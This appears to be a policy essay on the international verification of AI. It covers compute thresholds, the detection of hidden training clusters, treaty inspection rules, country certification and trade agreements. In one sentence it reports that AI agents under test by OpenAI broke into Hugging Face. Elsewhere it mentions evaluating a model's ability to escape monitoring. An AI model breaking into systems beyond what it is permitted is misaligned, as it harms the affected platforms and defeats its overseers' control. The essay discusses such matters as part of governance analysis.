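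Kaplan wrote "most", and the strongest models may well have used more. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), on the forum LessWrong, called the disclosure very bad news for agreements that depend on verifying compute. In reply, Vladimir Nesov lowered his estimate of 3 × 10²⁶ operations for one group of Claude models, but argued that the most dangerous abilities might still require 10²⁶ or more. Anthropic believes that it trains more efficiently than its competitors, so other developers' models may be further above the line.

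Even with those qualifications, a threshold of 10²⁶ would have exempted many capable models. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that reliance on a 10²⁶ threshold had left the incident outside regulation, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Anthropic has recommended 10²⁵ since June, and expects the lower threshold to cover more of its own models than of most competitors'.

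The disclosure is as much a problem for outside monitoring. Analysts had studied these models for months and still overestimated the computing used to train them by a factor of several. A foreign government with the same public evidence could not have refuted a false declaration that a run had stayed below the limit. If a strong model takes less computing than outsiders thought, a secret project can also be smaller than they would think to look for.

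Lowering the compute threshold catches more models but makes hidden runs harder to find. Extending Scher and colleagues' figures for 16 chips gives an estimate of how many H100s a developer would need to reach each threshold in 90 days. Koopmanschap and Barten describe what a site of about that size looks like from outside.

| Operations | H100 chips for 90 days | Cost of the chips in 2025 | What outsiders would see |
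|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁶ | About 13,000 | US$400 million | Large cooling plant that satellites reliably pick out |
| 10²⁵ | About 1,300 | US$40 million | Air-cooled chillers like those on a hospital or hotel |
| 10²⁴ | About 130 | US$4 million | Roughly a shipping container, with ordinary air conditioning |

The figures are based on chips doing useful work half the time, which is realistic for a well-run cluster but optimistic for a hidden one. The million chips that may remain untraced could support more than 70 simultaneous runs of 10²⁶ operations each. Electricity bills would not be enough to identify a hidden cluster either, because smelters also draw a lot of power around the clock, and American officials have counted 137 cryptocurrency mines, some of which draw up to 500 megawatts.

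A fixed compute threshold would also go out of date quickly. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls threefold a year. At that rate, a level that takes 10²⁶ operations to reach today would take 10²⁵ in a little over two years. Their draft agreement would let its technical body revise the definition of a monitored cluster. WTO members need consensus to change an obligation, so they would probably take longer to update a threshold.

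Four of the proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare would ban training above a set amount of compute, with thresholds ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations. A ban at 10²⁷ would not have affected most of the 2026 Claude models. Two of the four also set a licensing threshold of 10²⁵, which would have covered many of them.

Sacks's objection is weaker against a reporting duty than against a ban. He warned that a 10²⁵ line would raise costs for smaller developers and so help the richest laboratories. A ban or an expensive safety regime might do that, but filling in a form would cost little for a developer that can pay for more than a thousand advanced chips. An agreement could therefore sensibly require reports well below the level at which it restricts anything. Scher and colleagues take this approach, with a ban on training above 10²⁴ operations and required approval and monitoring from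 10²².

A single total also fails to distinguish between kinds of training. Developers first train a model to predict text (pretraining), then improve it through trial and error with rewards (reinforcement learning). The second stage can add far more ability per operation. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute based AI policies* estimates that the reinforcement learning behind o1, an early OpenAI reasoning model, took less than 10% of the computing used to pretrain GPT-4o, the company's earlier general model. A regulator who added the two together would have found almost the same total for a model with this extra training as for one without it.

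Pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text it has not seen, is a possible alternative to compute as the quantity governments notify. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed in November 2026 that laboratories set common limits partly on this measure. Kaplan finds it a useful research tool but sees drawbacks in using it as a limit. It ignores the reinforcement learning stage, and Anthropic's own figures show how much that stage matters. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140 on the company's index of abilities, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*. Lorica (2026) explains in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that laboratories under a limit on pretraining would have a reason to do more reinforcement learning, which brings its own safety problems. They could also spend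 the waiting time finding better training methods.

Rival governments would have a more basic problem with loss. Anthropic and OpenAI measure it on different collections of text, so their numbers are not comparable, and an outsider would need the model itself to check either. Anthropic would rather combine tests of what the finished model can do, how well it can escape monitoring, and how much of the work on new models AI is doing. That combination is probably a better guide to danger than any one number, but it is far harder to verify than a count of chips, so compute remains useful as a trigger. Crossing the compute threshold obliges a government to report and exposes it to questions, but staying below it does not prove that a model is safe.

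### Why safety commitments are harder to check

Inspectors counting the chips in a building should get the same answer, but honest experts may disagree when they test whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon.

Some of the difficulty is technical and may be solved. An inspector has to know that the model being tested is the one the company uses, not a less dangerous version. Scher and Thiergart suggest running the test inside a sealed area of the chip that accepts only code both sides have approved. The inspector would get the result without seeing the model, and the owner would not see the test questions. The system would also check that the model file matched the one in use elsewhere. Nvidia's chips already have a basic form of this feature, but it may not withstand an attack by a government.

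It also remains unclear what to test. Scher and Thiergart call the science of evaluating models immature and warn that many important properties may remain unverifiable even if the security problems are solved. Baker and colleagues note that even if inspectors could prove a model scored below some threshold on a risk test, governments would still need a separate argument that the score is related to the risk.

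Access alone does not settle such questions. Much of the redacted evidence behind METR's November 2026 assessment of Anthropic had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were significantly unsure which to accept, even though they were cooperating, spoke the same technical language and had no national interest at stake. Inspectors from a rival government would see less evidence and have more reason to choose an alarming interpretation.

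Companies have started to turn some of these judgements into numbers. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes publishing how much of its research AI performs, how well people oversee its AI agents, and how it divides its computing between uses, with embedded evaluators to check the figures. A treaty could use such measures in regular notifications. Governments would first have to agree on definitions, much as WTO members have to decide what counts as a subsidy. Dean and Larsen, for instance, would limit the share of computing that companies spend on making models more capable, which in their example falls from 66% to 20%. That share depends on how one separates capability research from safety research, and a project that makes a model easier to control may also make it more useful.

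Chip declarations therefore mostly raise questions of fact, while safety commitments mostly require judgement. The kind of rule Baker and colleagues have in mind, that a model's risks must be "manageable" before release, can hardly work unless someone has the authority to judge them unmanageable.

### A treaty with its own council

Scher and colleagues would give that authority to the United States and China, the two leading AI powers. These countries would be the first members of an Executive Council that governs the proposed agreement. Other countries could join the agreement, and powerful ones might be added to the council. A technical body would run the inspections and advise the council.

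The draft's dispute article comes from the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 and sets deadlines in hours and days. These could let the parties act while a violation continues, which the WTO's timetable rarely allows.

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a member that suspects another of hiding chemical weapons can demand an inspection anywhere on the other's territory at short notice. The inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the convention's Executive Council vote within 12 hours to stop it, and neither the accuser nor the accused can vote. Like the WTO's negative consensus, this prevents the accused government from blocking the next step.

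The rule would be hard to copy in an agreement led by two rivals. If only the United States and China sat on the council, and each accused the other, nobody would be left to vote. A fast procedure may also go unused. No member asked for one of these inspections in the convention's first 25 years, probably because a false accusation would be embarrassing and a correct one would demand a response.

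The draft's more original idea is about the burden of proof. Under the article on chip use, if the technical body cannot get enough assurance that a group of chips is not doing forbidden work, the owner must switch the chips off until it can. Under WTO rules, a disputed measure stays in force until the complainant has won, and often for years afterwards. Because doubt counts against the suspected government under the draft, that government would have a strong reason to make its sites easy to inspect, unless it simply refused to switch the chips off.

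A refusal would lead to diplomatic pressure and economic sanctions, and possibly to stronger action to disrupt the work. Unlike WTO retaliation, these penalties would not be limited to the harm done. They might be effective against a smaller country, but the United States and China would be punishing each other with no neutral judge to decide who was right. The draft addresses this mainly by encouraging each of them to gather its own intelligence.

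It also accommodates secrecy by letting sensitive sites have more automated monitoring and less access for foreign inspectors. This is a narrower way to deal with national security than the WTO's exception, because a government could limit inspectors' access but could not use security as a reason to escape monitoring altogether. The weakness is that military sites would get the lightest physical checks, and the automated devices meant to replace inspectors still need years of development.

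Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their agreement would give up useful AI abilities, end the American lead, risk leaks and burden industry. It would also restrict research on AI methods, because better methods would otherwise make up for the limits on computing. Monitors would have to track thousands or tens of thousands of researchers. Scher and colleagues accept that governments do not want such an agreement now.

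For most readers, whether the draft's restrictions are justified depends on the premise that superintelligence built with today's methods would probably be catastrophic, which the drafters do not try to prove in full. Someone who thinks the danger is smaller could still use the draft's chip-counting methods and deadlines without the ban. The drafters suggest starting with transparency and confidence-building measures and adding obligations in stages. Trade rules developed in the same order, though over decades.

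The draft keeps one feature of the trading system, the use of market access to attract members. Sales of AI chips between parties would carry a presumption of approval, and sales to outsiders a presumption of denial.

### Certifying countries

The proposal in *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Robert Trager and colleagues, 2023) would rely much more heavily on trade. An International AI Organization would certify countries, rather than companies or individual AI systems. To qualify, a government would have to show that its regulation of AI meets international standards. Countries in the scheme would ban imports of goods whose supply chains use AI from uncertified countries, and could refuse to export specialised chips to those countries.

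Civil aviation provides a working model. The International Civil Aviation Organization sets standards and audits how well each government supervises its airlines. The US aviation regulator separately assesses governments against those standards, and when a country fails, its airlines cannot add flights to the United States. This gives airlines that want to grow a reason to press their governments for better inspectors. Trager and colleagues also draw on the bodies that set rules on shipping and money laundering.

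Certification avoids the worst problem with inspecting safety directly, which is that foreign officials would need access to the models. Instead, a country's own regulators examine its companies' models, and the international body examines the regulators. Unlike existing WTO rules, certification also puts pressure on countries that do not regulate, because their developers would lose customers abroad if allowed to release untested systems.

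The obvious objection is that countries might not dare to fail the United States or China. An aviation regulator can downgrade a small country at little cost to its own economy. A country that shut out all American or Chinese goods made with AI would hurt itself badly, and the same problem kept Antigua from using its right to retaliate. The scheme also covers only civilian AI, while the two largest powers worry most about each other's military projects.

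The trade ban would also be difficult to apply. A car, a shirt or a bank statement may depend on AI at some stage of production, and no customs form records it. A ban limited to products with AI inside them would be easier for border officials to enforce but would leave most of the economic benefit of unregulated AI intact. Refusing to export chips is simpler, since few companies make them and governments already license their sale.

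WTO law would be another obstacle, though perhaps not a fatal one. A ban on goods from uncertified members would treat trading partners differently, which the rules generally forbid. The United States ran a similar scheme from 1996, barring shrimp from countries it had not certified as protecting sea turtles from fishing nets. Several Asian countries complained. In 1998 the Appellate Body found that the measure could in principle fall under the exception for conserving natural resources, but that the United States had applied it in an arbitrary and discriminatory way. The United States then made the programme more flexible and offered to negotiate with the countries concerned, and in 2001 the Appellate Body accepted the revised version.

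The case suggests that import bans tied to another country's regulations can survive a WTO challenge if they allow different ways of reaching the same goal. But it involved an exception for natural resources, and certifiers of AI would have to rely on a different one, such as the exception for protecting human life. They would also have to show that a shirt designed with the help of an untested model endangers someone.

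Under certification, a country has to earn market access first and could lose most of it at once, whereas a WTO member has access until it loses a case, and then loses only as much as the harm it caused. This gives certification force against medium-sized economies, but it also makes each decision to withhold a certificate highly contentious politically. The Financial Action Task Force, the anti-money-laundering body, reduces this problem with a "grey list" of countries under closer monitoring, and an AI organisation would probably need something similar.

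### Using trade agreements

A third group would avoid building a new institution. In *Toward international cooperation on foundational AI models* (2023), Joshua Meltzer of the Brookings Institution argued for a larger role for trade agreements. Governments already use these agreements to align technical standards and to accept each other's product tests. An agreement could extend this to AI, so that a test by an approved laboratory in one country would count in another. Developers would save money and have a commercial reason to be tested. Trade ministries could use their existing committees, notification forms and arbitration rules.

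Some of this exists in an early form. Singapore, Chile and New Zealand signed the Digital Economy Partnership Agreement in 2020, and South Korea has since joined. The members promise to try to promote ethical frameworks for AI, but the wording is so soft that it is hard to imagine a member losing a dispute over it. Neither the United States nor China was a founding member, although China has applied to join.

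Recent trade agreements can also hinder verification. The agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada, in force since 2020, forbids each government from demanding a foreign company's source code, or the algorithms in it, as a condition of selling its software. Regulators may still ask for code in a specific investigation. A rule requiring inspection of every powerful model before release, even without specific suspicion, would be harder to fit within that exception. Negotiators wrote the clause to stop governments from extracting trade secrets, but AI safety inspectors may need access to the same code.

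Nothing in trade law prevents advocates from writing an explicit exception for safety tests. The harder objection is that trade agreements rely largely on complaints from exporters. The method therefore suits commitments that exporters care about, such as a common format for test reports or prompt notice of new AI rules, but is of little use for a cap on chips.

Few governments would sign such an agreement without the usual security exception, which would let a government withhold information about many of its largest AI projects.
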